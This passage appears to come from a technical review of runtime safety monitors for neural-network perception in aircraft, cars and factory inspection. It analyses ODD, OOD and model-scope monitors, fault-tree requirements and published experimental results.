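An accuracy figure would count each of these as one mistake. The table shows that engineers could make the third error harmless by changing the landing logic to abort for baggage too, without retraining the network. The accuracy of the ranking depends on how well the analysts know what the rest of the system does with each answer. If another team later changes the landing logic, a harmless error can become deadly even though the detector and its test results stay the same.

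Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, note that ISO 21448, the car standard for harm without malfunction, gives no detailed guidance on rating severity, so it offers analysts little help with the severity column. They also classify errors by their pattern over time, which a table of single mistakes leaves out. For the air taxi, one missed image and a full second of missed images would both belong in the last row, but only the longer miss lets the aircraft descend.

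Risk also depends on how often each error happens, and that can vary a great deal with the conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and estimate the model's reliability separately in each. They represent each estimate as a belief and an uncertainty. With s successes and f failures, these are

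belief in success = s / (s + f + W) and uncertainty = W / (s + f + W),

where W is usually the number of possible outcomes, here 2. Suppose the air taxi's detector has worked on all of 998 approaches in daylight and all of 8 at dusk. The uncertainty is 0.002 in daylight and 0.2 at dusk. Pooling all 1,006 approaches gives 0.002 again, which hides how little anyone knows about dusk.

When the situation is unclear, the method divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probability. If it is 70% likely to be dusk, a failure counts as 0.7 of a failure at dusk and 0.3 of one in daylight. Herd and colleagues applied the method to a current object detector for road scenes and report that it reveals weak spots and gaps in the data that a single failure rate hides.

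The method requires someone to check afterwards whether each answer was right, and it assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within a situation. If "dusk" covers both dry and wet concrete, and the detector fails only on wet concrete, the estimated failure rate for dusk will be too low whenever it rains. Herd and colleagues leave combining several components to later work, so these estimates do not yet give a risk for the whole aircraft.

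System-level analysis can also set limits on the model's accuracy. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) sets such limits for a road-sign classifier. The car drives normally while the classifier's expected accuracy is above 70%, restricts its speed when expected accuracy is between 40% and 70%, and ends autonomous driving below 40%. The monitor has to estimate this accuracy from the image, which is only a substitute for knowing whether the classifier's answer is right.

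### Deriving the condition automatically

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculate which network outputs would keep the rest of the system safe. They leave the network itself out of the analysis, so the result applies to any network.

Their example is TaxiNet, a network that Boeing developed to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and which direction it is pointing. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

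The simplest version of the analysis divides position into left, centre and right, and heading into left, straight and right. "Centre" means within 2.7 m of the line. The algorithm then has five steps:

1. Combine the models of the controller and the aircraft's movement, let the network's estimates take any value, and add an error state for leaving the taxiway or turning too far.
2. Work backwards. If the aircraft can reach the error state from some state without a further estimate from the network, count that state as an error too.
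3. Merge the states that an observer of the chosen signals cannot tell apart. If any of them is an error, treat the merged state as an error.
4. Allow any sequence of signals that the system could never produce, since forbidding it would serve no purpose.
5. Remove the error state. The sequences that remain form the condition on the network.

This is the *weakest* condition on the chosen signals. If those signals include both the true states and the estimates, a network keeps the modelled aircraft safe if and only if it meets the condition. Păsăreanu and colleagues first check that the aircraft would be safe with perfect perception, because otherwise the fault would lie in the controller.

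The following run shows what the condition permits. The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead.

| Estimate | True state | Network's estimate | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Centre, straight | Centre, pointing left | Turn right | The aircraft is now on the right, pointing right |
| Second | Right, pointing right | Centre, straight | Go straight | The aircraft leaves the taxiway |

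Both estimates are wrong, but only the second violates the condition. After the first, the aircraft can still recover if it turns left. Three of the nine possible estimates would make the controller turn left, and one of them, "centre, pointing right", gives the wrong position. The network can therefore be wrong without violating the condition, as long as its estimate leads to the right command.

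### True states and estimated states

One way to write the rule for the second estimate is:

if the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the estimate must be one of the three that lead to a left turn.

Testers can use this rule directly, because they know the true position for every test image. The rule is easier to satisfy than a requirement for perfect answers, and Păsăreanu and colleagues' industrial partner uses such rules to help work out requirements. During operation, however, a monitor cannot check the "if" part, because the network is the aircraft's only source for its position.

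The algorithm can also produce a condition that involves only the estimates. For the run above, it is:

after a first estimate that leads to a right turn, the next estimate must lead to a left turn.

A monitor can check this because it receives every estimate. The condition works even if all the estimates are wrong, because in the model the estimates determine the commands, which determine how the aircraft moves. A monitor that starts from a known position can therefore calculate where the aircraft must be. The monitor for this simple version has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the model aircraft can reach.

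The monitor calculates the aircraft's position, so engineers must know in advance the starting position, the controller's rules and how the aircraft responds. If a gust pushes the aircraft sideways or a wheel slips, the calculated position is wrong from then on. The monitor may then block correct estimates or, worse, accept fatal ones. Engineers could add gusts to the model, but the monitor would then have to allow for every position the aircraft might be in, and it would forbid more estimates as the range of possible positions grew.

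Even in the model, the monitor intervenes often. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured TaxiNet's error rates on 11,108 images. In 30% of the images where the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network estimated that it was pointing left. At these error rates, the network would violate the condition by its second estimate in about 8% of runs. The probability of a violation approaches 1 as the aircraft taxis for longer, though more slowly with a more accurate version of the network. The monitor is safe in the model, but on a long taxiway it would almost certainly stop the aircraft at some point.

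A less drastic response is to take another picture. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) adds a check on the network's internal behaviour, which 82.1% of the images pass. If an image fails, the system reads the camera again, and it aborts only after a set number of consecutive failures. The analysis treats each new image as an independent draw from conditions that never change, but in fog the next image will probably fail as well.

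The calculation is fast. With 303 possible outputs instead of nine, it took 82 seconds on a laptop and produced a monitor with 301 states. Păsăreanu and colleagues expect trouble with larger systems, because the number of combined states can grow very rapidly.

The air taxi's problem is more basic because, although an aircraft's commands largely determine where it is on a taxiway, they don't affect whether a mechanic walks onto a landing pad. The detector could give the same series of all-clears whether the pad is empty or occupied, so the third step of the algorithm counts the whole series as an error. The only safe condition on the detector's outputs is that it never gives an all-clear for long enough to start a descent. A monitor that enforced this condition would be perfectly safe but would never let the air taxi land.

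### Forecasting the safety measure

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, don't derive a rule at all. They train a second network to predict how close the system will soon come to violating its safety requirement. For an aircraft that must stay within 5 m of the centre line, the safety measure is

y = |true distance from the line| − 5 m,

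and the requirement fails when y reaches zero. The forecaster receives the recent outputs of the taxiing network, the recent values of y, and facts about the situation, such as the time of day and the cloud cover. It needs no access to the inside of the taxiing network, which is useful when another company supplied it.

The forecaster predicts a range of values for the next three seconds, roughly the time a person needs to take over. The monitor raises an alarm if a pessimistic value from this range reaches zero. Sharifi and colleagues trained and tested four types of forecaster on 1,996 simulated taxi runs and on a smaller set of simulated car journeys. The best overall was a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network designed for forecasting. At the most pessimistic setting, with only 0.5% of the predicted distribution above the value used, it gave these results:

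| Requirement | Violations forecast | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of the line | Nearly 100% | 92% |
| Aircraft within 5 degrees of the line's direction | 93% | 31% |
| Car within 5 m of the lane's centre | 98.5% | 60.5% |

For the aircraft's heading, more than two-thirds of the alarms were false. Using the middle of the forecast instead raised the share of correct alarms to 80%, but the monitor then missed 38% of the violations. The forecast took about 2 milliseconds, which was fast enough.

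The result for the 5 m limit probably overstates how good the forecaster is. In many runs, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 m to one side of the real one, and it is easy to forecast that an aircraft already 6 m off will still be too far off a second later. Even one of the weaker forecasters, which received no outputs from the taxiing network, predicted nearly all of these violations, though only 71% of its alarms were correct. The testers also trained the forecaster on the earlier part of each run and tested it on the last fifth, so the figures don't measure how well it would do on a new runway or in unfamiliar weather.

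Engineers need a realistic simulator and many examples of violations to train the forecaster. If the simulated camera images are easier than real ones, the forecaster will learn the wrong pattern of errors and may give no warning when the real network starts to fail.

The method also needs the true value of y during operation. Sharifi and colleagues would get it from satellite positioning for the aircraft, or from radar for the distance between a car and an object ahead. They argue that this assumption is not restrictive, because engineers should write safety requirements in measurable terms anyway. This is reasonable for taxiing, although a simple alarm at 4 m might then provide much of the same benefit. The study didn't test this, because it compared the forecasters only with each other. For the air taxi, y would depend on the distance to the nearest person, so the aircraft would have to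 find that person before it could measure y. The forecast can give earlier warning only of a danger that the aircraft can already measure.

### Checking against a second sensor

A laser scanner can supply some of the missing information about the pad. It cannot recognise people, but it can detect that something solid is there. The monitor's rule could be:

if the scanner finds an object on the pad where the detector reports nothing, treat the pad as occupied.

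This rule catches missed people but not mislabelled ones. If the detector reports a worker as baggage, the scanner also finds an object there, so the rule detects no conflict. The air taxi can avoid this problem by refusing to land on any object. For the car, that would be the overcautious laser rule that Ferreira and colleagues reject, because roads are full of vehicles. A landing pad is supposed to be empty, so the same rule would cause far fewer unnecessary interventions there. A monitor for the pad therefore doesn't have to recognize people if it can detect objects the size of a person.

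Ferreira and colleagues doubt that backup sensors help when a familiar kind of object looks unlike the training examples, as when a model trained on pedestrians in summer sees them in winter clothes. A second camera with a similar network would tend to make the same mistakes, but a laser that measures shape and height should depend much less on what people wear.

But the laser scanner also misses people, and it fails as a monitor when it misses the same people as the detector. The fault tree for the air taxi requires the monitor to catch four out of five cases in which the detector misses someone for a full second. Suppose the scanner misses 4% of people who are standing and 60% of people who are lying down. Its overall miss rate might be only about 5%, because few people lie down on a landing pad. But if half of the people whom the detector misses are lying down, the scanner misses 32% of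 the people whom the detector misses. That is 1.6 times the 20% that the fault tree allows. With the tree's other two paths unchanged, the total rate of descents onto people rises from 3.3 to 4.5 per 100 million approaches. Engineers should therefore test the scanner on people whom the detector has missed.

The monitor also has to match the two sensors in space and time. At a height of 30 m, an error of 2 degrees in the scanner's mounting angle shifts an object by about 1 m. At 10 m/s, a delay of 0.1 s between the laser reading and the image adds another metre. Somebody at the edge of the pad could then appear to be outside it. The monitor can search a wider area to allow for this, but people standing safely beside the pad will then cause more false alarms.

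Satellite positioning could serve the same purpose for the taxiing aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that other sensors may sometimes provide the true state, and the monitor could then use the more permissive rule that refers to that state. The position would have to be accurate enough to distinguish left, centre and right. An error of 3 m could make an aircraft appear to be in the centre when it is more than halfway from the line to the 8 m limit.

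When two sensors disagree, the monitor cannot determine which one is wrong. The air taxi can treat the pad as occupied and climb away if it has enough height and battery. A car on a motorway has no equally safe option, because braking hard for an object that isn't there can cause a rear-end collision.

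## Which measurable conditions stand in for the safety property?

A laser scanner can check the landing pad directly, but many AI components have no second sensor for such a check. Engineers then usually monitor the model's operating conditions instead. If the image is bright and sharp and the aircraft is at the right height, they expect the detector to be right, and the landing logic accepts its all-clear.

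Such a monitor checks that the image is good enough, as a substitute for the safety property that the aircraft never descends towards an occupied pad. This substitution assumes that the detector is right whenever the image is good enough, and that a correct output from the detector is enough to keep the aircraft off people. Either assumption can fail while the monitor reports nothing, as the second does when the mechanic walks onto the pad at 12 m.

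*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four kinds of indirect evidence that a monitor can use when it cannot know what is in front of the camera: another sensor, background knowledge such as the laws of motion, consistency over time, and the network's internal behaviour. Brightness and height are weaker evidence than all four, because they only indicate how hard the task is.

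Torens and colleagues quote guidance from the aviation regulator EASA that calls for the ability to monitor whether a model's inputs stay within the range and distribution for which its performance is guaranteed.

### ODD violations, OOD inputs and OMS inputs

Dario and colleagues sort the inputs that a monitor should reject into three categories:

| Category | Meaning | Air taxi example | Typical check |
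|---|---|---|---|
| ODD violation | The model is working outside the conditions it was designed for | The landing logic uses an image taken from 60 m | Fixed rules on data from other sensors, such as an altimeter |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) input | The conditions are within the ODD, but the input is unlike the training data | Someone has painted the pad bright red | A statistical comparison with the training images |
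| Out-of-model-scope (OMS) input | This particular model gives a wrong answer | The detector misses a worker on an ordinary day | Signs of trouble in the model's internal values or its output |

ODD monitors are the easiest to certify, because engineers can verify a fixed rule such as "between 20 and 50 m". But Dario and colleagues point out that ODD monitoring "does not focus on safety conditions", since it only marks where performance may drop.

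OOD monitors have to learn what is normal. A simple one calculates a few properties of every training image, such as its brightness, and rejects new images whose values are extreme. Dario and colleagues treat the training distribution as lying inside the ODD because developers are supposed to collect data to match it, though in practice they often don't. When Dario and colleagues checked a public set of runway images against the ODD they had written for the task, only 64% of the training images were inside it, and they had to discard the rest.

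The OMS category has the most precise definition and is the hardest to check. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. Everything outside D_f is OMS. If developers retrain the network, this set changes, even if the training images and the ODD stay the same. A monitor cannot calculate Ω(x), since it would then have no need of the model, so it looks for signs that the model is in difficulty.

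Cheng and colleagues describe a common technique that puts a box around the network's normal internal values. For each neuron in a chosen layer, engineers record the lowest and highest values that occur on the training images, and widen this range slightly. During operation, the monitor rejects an input if any neuron leaves its range. A single box can include many combinations of values that never occurred on the training images. If two neurons have values near (1, 1) for half of the images and near (9, 9) for the other half, the box also accepts (1, 9). Engineers can reduce this problem by grouping the images first and giving each group its own box.

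Guérin and colleagues also recommend leaving out the training images that the model got wrong, because these stretch the box. In their tests, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

Rejecting low-confidence answers is simpler, but a network can be highly confident in a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of at least 95%.

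Papers do not yet use the terms OMS and OOD consistently. Dario and colleagues count any monitor that reads the model's internal values or output as an OMS monitor, including many that their inventors called OOD detectors. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) call an input out of model scope if the network's internal values lack the features it needs for the task. They trained a network to locate the corners of a runway and broke its internal values down into 512 recurring patterns. A simple classifier could tell whether a picture contained a runway from only about 34 of these patterns. Given one image with a runway and one without, it scored the runway image higher 96% of the time.

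This is a good result for a monitor whose reasoning engineers can inspect. However, Valentin and colleagues made the images without a runway by cropping photographs so that all four runway corners were missing. Detecting these is much easier than detecting a wrong estimate on an image that shows the runway, and the network makes those mistakes too. Its typical error was 1.9 pixels, but a minority of difficult images raised the average to 4.4, and an error of more than two pixels can misplace the aircraft by hundreds of metres. It remains unclear whether the monitor would reject the difficult images.

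### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Much research on monitoring treats unfamiliar inputs as a stand-in for wrong answers. Guérin and colleagues argue that the set of unfamiliar inputs differs from the set of inputs that produce wrong answers, and that the difference matters for safety.

Their first objection is that nobody can say where "unfamiliar" begins. They brightened a set of test pictures in steps and measured a classifier's accuracy at each:

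| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 94% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 4 | 38% |

The pictures at factor 2 are clearly unlike the originals, yet the model gets four out of five right. If the monitor rejects them all, most of its alarms are false, but accepting them lets through about three times as many errors as before. The training data do not show which is better.

The second objection would apply even if the boundary were perfect. A model can be right about an unfamiliar input, and rejecting that input makes the system less available. It can also be wrong about a familiar input, and an OOD monitor misses that error because it is designed to accept familiar inputs.

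To measure this, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which is easy in an experiment because the researchers know where each picture came from. They combined 27 collections of unfamiliar pictures with two networks. Some collections contained new kinds of object, which the network could not name correctly. These are the most favourable cases for an OOD detector, yet in most of them the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It did worse when the unfamiliar pictures were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

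In operation, the share of missed errors could be far higher than 7%, because it rises as unfamiliar inputs become rarer. Suppose a network gets 94% of familiar pictures right. Given 10,000 familiar pictures and 10,000 of new kinds, it makes 600 errors on the familiar ones and gets all the new ones wrong. A perfect OOD detector then misses 600 of 10,600 errors, or about 6%. With only 100 new pictures, the same detector misses 600 of 700 errors, or about 86%. An air taxi that lands at the same few vertiports every day is much closer to the second case.

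Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. This is right for comparing monitors, and their tests of six real ones support it, since the ranking depended on the measure used. However, they don't consider one argument for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Engineers can measure the error rate on familiar inputs before deployment and include it in the fault tree, but they can't do this for unfamiliar inputs. On this view, an OOD monitor rejects unfamiliar inputs so that the measured rate still applies, and something else has to deal with the errors found in testing.

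### Limits from the model's score: the weld inspection trial

Somebody has to choose a monitor's limits, whatever its category. Kaakai and Raffi did so for a Renault plant where robots weld rear axles. An inspector looks at photographs of each weld and classifies it as compliant, non-compliant or unknown. Because almost all welds are compliant, the inspector's attention is likely to drift, so Renault developed a model to make a preliminary assessment.

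Together with Renault's staff, Kaakai and Raffi identified brightness and blur as the conditions that affected the model most. They altered images to cover a range of conditions and measured the model's F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of its positive results that are correct) and recall R (the share of real positives that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

They set the limits where this score fell sharply. The property to monitor was that every image since start-up has stayed within the permitted ranges of brightness and blur.

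LNE, a French testing and certification body, evaluated the monitor on 11,000 images. An alarm counted as correct if the image had medium or heavy degradation, and as false if it had slight degradation or none.

| Degradation | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Too dark | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Too bright | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The monitor caught nearly all badly degraded images, but between a fifth and a third of its alarms were false. Kaakai and Raffi accept that this is too many.

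Kaakai and Raffi say recall matters because passing a bad weld is dangerous, but LNE calculated these figures by counting degraded images, not wrong verdicts on welds. A recall of 0.99 means that the monitor flagged 99% of the images that were clearly too dark. The model may have classified many of those welds correctly, and it may have passed bad welds in well-lit images, which the monitor was not meant to flag.

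The feared event here would be something like an axle breaking on the road because a bad weld left the factory. Kaakai and Raffi want monitors to detect precursors of such events, but they derive both limits in this trial from the model's score, which can stay the same even when the model misses more bad welds. Suppose that finding a bad weld counts as a positive result, and that in normal light the model finds 95% of bad welds with a precision of 0.80. In dim light it finds only 80%, with a precision of 0.95. The F1 score is 0.87 in both cases, but the model misses four times as many bad welds in dim light.

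To base the brightness limit on the feared event, the engineers would have to plot the share of bad welds the AI component misses against brightness, and set the limit where that share exceeds what the plant can tolerate. They could use the same test images for this plot. The tolerable share depends on how many of the missed welds the inspector still catches, so it has to come from a safety analysis of the whole inspection process.

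### Limits from data and judgement: the air taxi flight tests

Torens and colleagues set limits on height, speed and camera angle from data and judgement. To test these limits, they flew a drone twelve times in October 2022 and deliberately left the ODD on six of those flights by flying too high, too low or too fast, or by tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The camera recorded 6,993 images. The team labelled a random sample of 587, in which mannequins appeared 684 times.

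| | All labelled images | Only images within the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The detector missed about half of the mannequins across all the images and 13% of those within the ODD. Filtering clearly improves the detector's average performance, but these results don't show that the limits are in the right place, because no flight was planned at a height between 40 and 80 m. An upper limit of 70 m instead of 50 m might have given much the same figures. The results also don't separate the effects of height, speed and camera angle, so any one of the limits could be useless.

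These figures appear to meet the requirement in the air taxi's fault tree that the monitor catch four out of five persistent misses. The detector found about 349 of the 684 mannequins and missed 335. Its recall within the ODD was 0.87, so the images there can have contained at most about 400 mannequins, of which it missed at most 52. At least 283 of the 335 misses, or more than four-fifths, therefore occurred outside the ODD, where the monitor would have rejected the image.

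The calculation would be misleading even if these were full seconds instead of single images, because half of the flights broke the rules on purpose. On a normal approach, the aircraft checks from the right height, at the right speed and with the camera pointing down. All the monitored conditions hold, so the monitor raises no alarm if the detector misses somebody. An ODD monitor is therefore useful when an aircraft strays from its planned approach, but it cannot protect against detector failures while the aircraft is following that approach.

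Torens and colleagues also built an OOD monitor based on four image properties suggested by perception experts: brightness, saturation (how strong the colours are), entropy (how varied the brightness values are, a measure of contrast) and the share of pixels that belong to an edge. They fitted a curve to each property's values in the training images and looked for the point beyond which there were too few examples to trust the network.

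This method sets the limit by how rare a value is, regardless of whether the detector fails there. It also makes some false alarms inevitable. If four independent checks each reject their most extreme 1%, about 4% of ordinary images fail at least one. Separate limits can also miss unusual combinations. For example, a dark image full of edges may be rare even if dark images and images full of edges are each common. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from the average, accounting for how the properties vary together.

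On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape covered the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the share of edge pixels never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it. Any limit between those values would have separated the two conditions perfectly. Only one of the four properties on the experts' list therefore detected this fault. Nobody would have known which one without the test, and a different fault might need a property that is not on the list.

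Torens and colleagues come closer to a feared event than the weld trial does, because they identify a missed person as the immediately unsafe case. But a full safety assessment was outside the scope of their work, and they didn't calculate any limit from a tolerable rate of missed people. Like the weld trial, they measure success by the model's accuracy. They count a mannequin as found only if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A badly placed box is often good enough for landing, because the aircraft should abort if a person is anywhere on the pad. The recall of 0.87 may therefore make the detector look more dangerous than it is.

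### Limits from the behaviour of the whole aircraft

Engineers can also place the limits where the whole aircraft starts to fail. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, did this in a flight simulator for an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera and a neural network. Each simulated run lasted about three minutes. A program chose the conditions for the next run, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe runs so that fewer runs were needed.

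One of the conditions was the time of day. The network had learned from images taken at 9 a.m. It did well around noon, but after 2 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway and the success rate dropped. The monitor therefore lets the system operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. An OOD monitor trained on the 9 a.m. images might well have rejected noon as unfamiliar, even though the aircraft performed better then than in the morning.

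Dirt on the lens gave a similar result. One of the two networks performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image. The other was worse on average but less sensitive to dirt. The monitor switches to the second network when dirt appears in any of those parts, a condition that no single limit on "image quality" could express.

He and Schumann take their safety properties from a safety risk analysis, and their rules about failures from a fault tree and an analysis of each component's failure modes. Under one rule, an aircraft near the right-hand edge of the runway must not point right for more than 10 seconds, because it might otherwise leave the runway. The monitored condition is clearly a precursor of the feared event.

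This rule is weak because it uses the network's own estimates of the aircraft's position and direction. If the network wrongly places the aircraft in the centre, the condition never becomes true and the aircraft can roll off the runway without an alarm. He and Schumann include a navigation system such as satellite positioning to improve the monitor, but they do not treat its measurements as verified. A property derived directly from a feared event can therefore still depend on the model being right.

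The approach also needs a simulator that reproduces whatever makes the network fail. He and Schumann would have missed the afternoon problem if their simulator had not drawn the aircraft's shadow.

### Present, near past and near future

The conditions so far mostly concern a single moment. Kaakai and Raffi propose to combine three time scales:

| Time scale | What the monitor examines | What it could catch on the air taxi |
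|---|---|---|
| Present | The current input, internal values or output | An image that is too dark |
| Near past | A window of recent values | A camera that has frozen and keeps sending the same image |
| Near future | A forecast from the current trend | Dusk that will make the images too dark before the approach ends |

Checking each image on its own is not enough to detect the frozen camera. If the last image before the fault was bright and sharp and showed an empty pad, that same image passes every brightness and blur check 15 times a second. A monitor that compares consecutive images would detect that they stay identical while the aircraft is moving.

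Monitoring the recent past also suits faults that show up as a pattern over time. He and Schumann check for a steering signal that swings back and forth, and for network outputs that jump around or stay constant for too long. Cheng and colleagues give the examples of an object that suddenly disappears from a video or changes its label. DLR's design includes a simple version for the pilot, which counts the images from the last 30 seconds that violated the ODD.

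Kaakai and Raffi want this time scale mainly to detect persistent failures, which they consider the greatest risk. But a check on the consistency of outputs can detect a failure only if the outputs vary. If the air taxi's detector finds a worker in some images and misses them in others, the output flickers and the monitor can react. If it misses the worker in every image, the output is steady and identical to the output for an empty pad, so the check cannot detect this worst kind of persistent failure.

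A window also takes time to fill. At a descent rate of 2 m/s, the aircraft loses 6 m while a three-second window fills, so engineers have to add 6 m to the height at which the monitor must trigger. A shorter window lets the monitor react faster but causes more false alarms. He and Schumann tolerate brief and infrequent violations for this reason.

Forecasts can recover some of that time. If the brightness of the images is 0.40, falls by 0.02 a minute and must stay above 0.30, the monitor can predict a violation in five minutes, and the air taxi can avoid starting a long approach. Cheng and colleagues describe a more elaborate method that predicts how a run will continue and uses earlier runs to calculate how wrong the prediction might be. The monitor can then establish that the property will hold with at least a chosen probability, provided that the new run resembles the earlier ones. Trends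 only help with gradual changes, though, so the monitor can't predict from the brightness of the images that a mechanic is about to walk onto the pad.

There is little evidence for combining checks on the present, the near past and the predicted future. Kaakai and Raffi tested only the checks on the present. Confiance.ai, the French research programme behind the trial, was still working on the other two and does not seem to have published the results since. He and Schumann tested rules on the near past in simulation and left prediction to future work.

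### Writing down what a condition stands for

Engineers could avoid some of these gaps by recording why they monitor each condition. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a proposed framework for robots and similar systems, lists what a specification should contain. For the air taxi's blur check, the entries might be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The image is sharp enough for the detector to find people |
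| Signal and update rate | Share of edge pixels, 15 times a second |
| Threshold | Below 0.05 |
| Response and deadline | Treat the pad as occupied and stop the descent within one second |
| Authority | The remote pilot decides whether the aircraft may try again |

The framework also recommends watching for gradual degradation. If the aircraft aborts more and more approaches because of blur, the lens is probably getting dirty, even if every abort went well.

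The list has no entry for the feared event, which would be the most useful addition for a substitute condition. The entry would name the harm (the aircraft descends onto someone the detector missed because of blur) and the evidence that the threshold prevents it. There is no such evidence yet for the value of 0.05. DLR's test established that the monitor can recognise tape on the lens, but not how much tape makes the detector lose people for a full second. To find out, the team could fly over the mannequins again, adding one layer of tape at a time, and record how long each miss lasts.

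## How much danger do these monitors remove, and at what cost?

A monitor that blocks every output makes any neural network safe but useless, as Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) note in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. A fair score therefore has to count both the bad outputs a monitor blocks and the good ones.

### Three measures

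Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) proposed three such measures in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In the simplest version, the model is either right or wrong about each of n test images, and the monitor either accepts or rejects each one:

- safety gain = wrong and rejected / n
- residual hazard = wrong and accepted / n
- availability cost = right but rejected / n

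Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's own error rate.

This version treats every error as equally dangerous. The general version replaces "right" and "wrong" with two scores for what happens after each image, one for safety (S) and one for progress with the mission (M). Averaged over all images,

- safety gain = S(model with monitor) − S(model alone)
- residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(model with monitor)
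- availability cost = M(model alone) − M(model with monitor).

Here the safety gain can be negative, since a monitor can make matters worse.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues applied the simple version to a small network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested the network on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not used in its training. An answer counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported one where there was none, or drew a box that didn't match the true one closely enough. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

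They then added three monitors in series: an ODD monitor for the aircraft's position and attitude, an OOD monitor using the same four image properties as DLR's, and an OMS monitor that put boxes around the network's internal values. The last two columns below are derived from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong, among rejected images | Wrong, among accepted images |
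|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% | 17.7% |

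Together, the monitors roughly halve the residual hazard, but they reject 41% of all images to do so, and the network was correct on about three-quarters of those. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accept, so an answer that all three monitors have accepted is only slightly more likely to be correct than an unchecked one.

Rejecting 41% of the images at random would achieve an average safety gain of 8.2%, compared with 9.7% for the three monitors. The ODD monitor rejected about 102 images that the AI component got wrong, compared with the 92 expected by chance, and the OOD monitor rejected about 91, compared with 85. Differences this small could easily be luck. The OMS monitor rejected about 88, compared with the 47 expected by chance, which is a real effect.

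Dario and colleagues observe that the monitors' separate gains nearly add up when the monitors are combined, and take this as evidence that the three categories complement each other. However, three monitors that rejected images at random, at the same rates, would also pass this test. Together they would keep 85% of the sum of their separate gains, while the real monitors kept 76%. The OOD monitor also adds nothing measurable to the other two. It rejects a further 13.1% of the images, and 17.6% of the answers on those images are wrong, the same share as among all the images that the other two accepted.

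ODD and OOD monitors check for unusual conditions rather than wrong answers, and most of these images were ordinary. Dario and colleagues say that availability is still too low for use in safety-critical systems.

### Corrupted images and the argument from rarity

The second experiment gave the OOD monitor a better chance. Dario and colleagues corrupted the same images in five ways at three strengths, which made 15 test sets. Five of the results for the OOD monitor show the range:

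| Corruption | Network wrong | Residual hazard | Availability cost | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, strong | 60.5% | 0% | 39.5% | 100% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, weak | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 99.8% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% | 79% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 19% |

On five of the 15 sets, the monitor removed all the danger by rejecting every image. This shows that it can recognise those corruptions, but a monitor that always rejects would have scored the same. With weak noise, the network was correct on about two-thirds of the images, and the monitor rejected almost all of these. With medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on only 31% of the images the monitor rejected, which is worse than chance.

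The OMS monitor did badly on noise. At the highest noise strength, the network was wrong on 81.6% of all the images but on only 36% of those the monitor rejected. This is probably because the monitor examines the internal values behind each detected runway, so it has nothing to examine when the network detects nothing. The equivalent case in an air taxi would be the detector missing a person completely.

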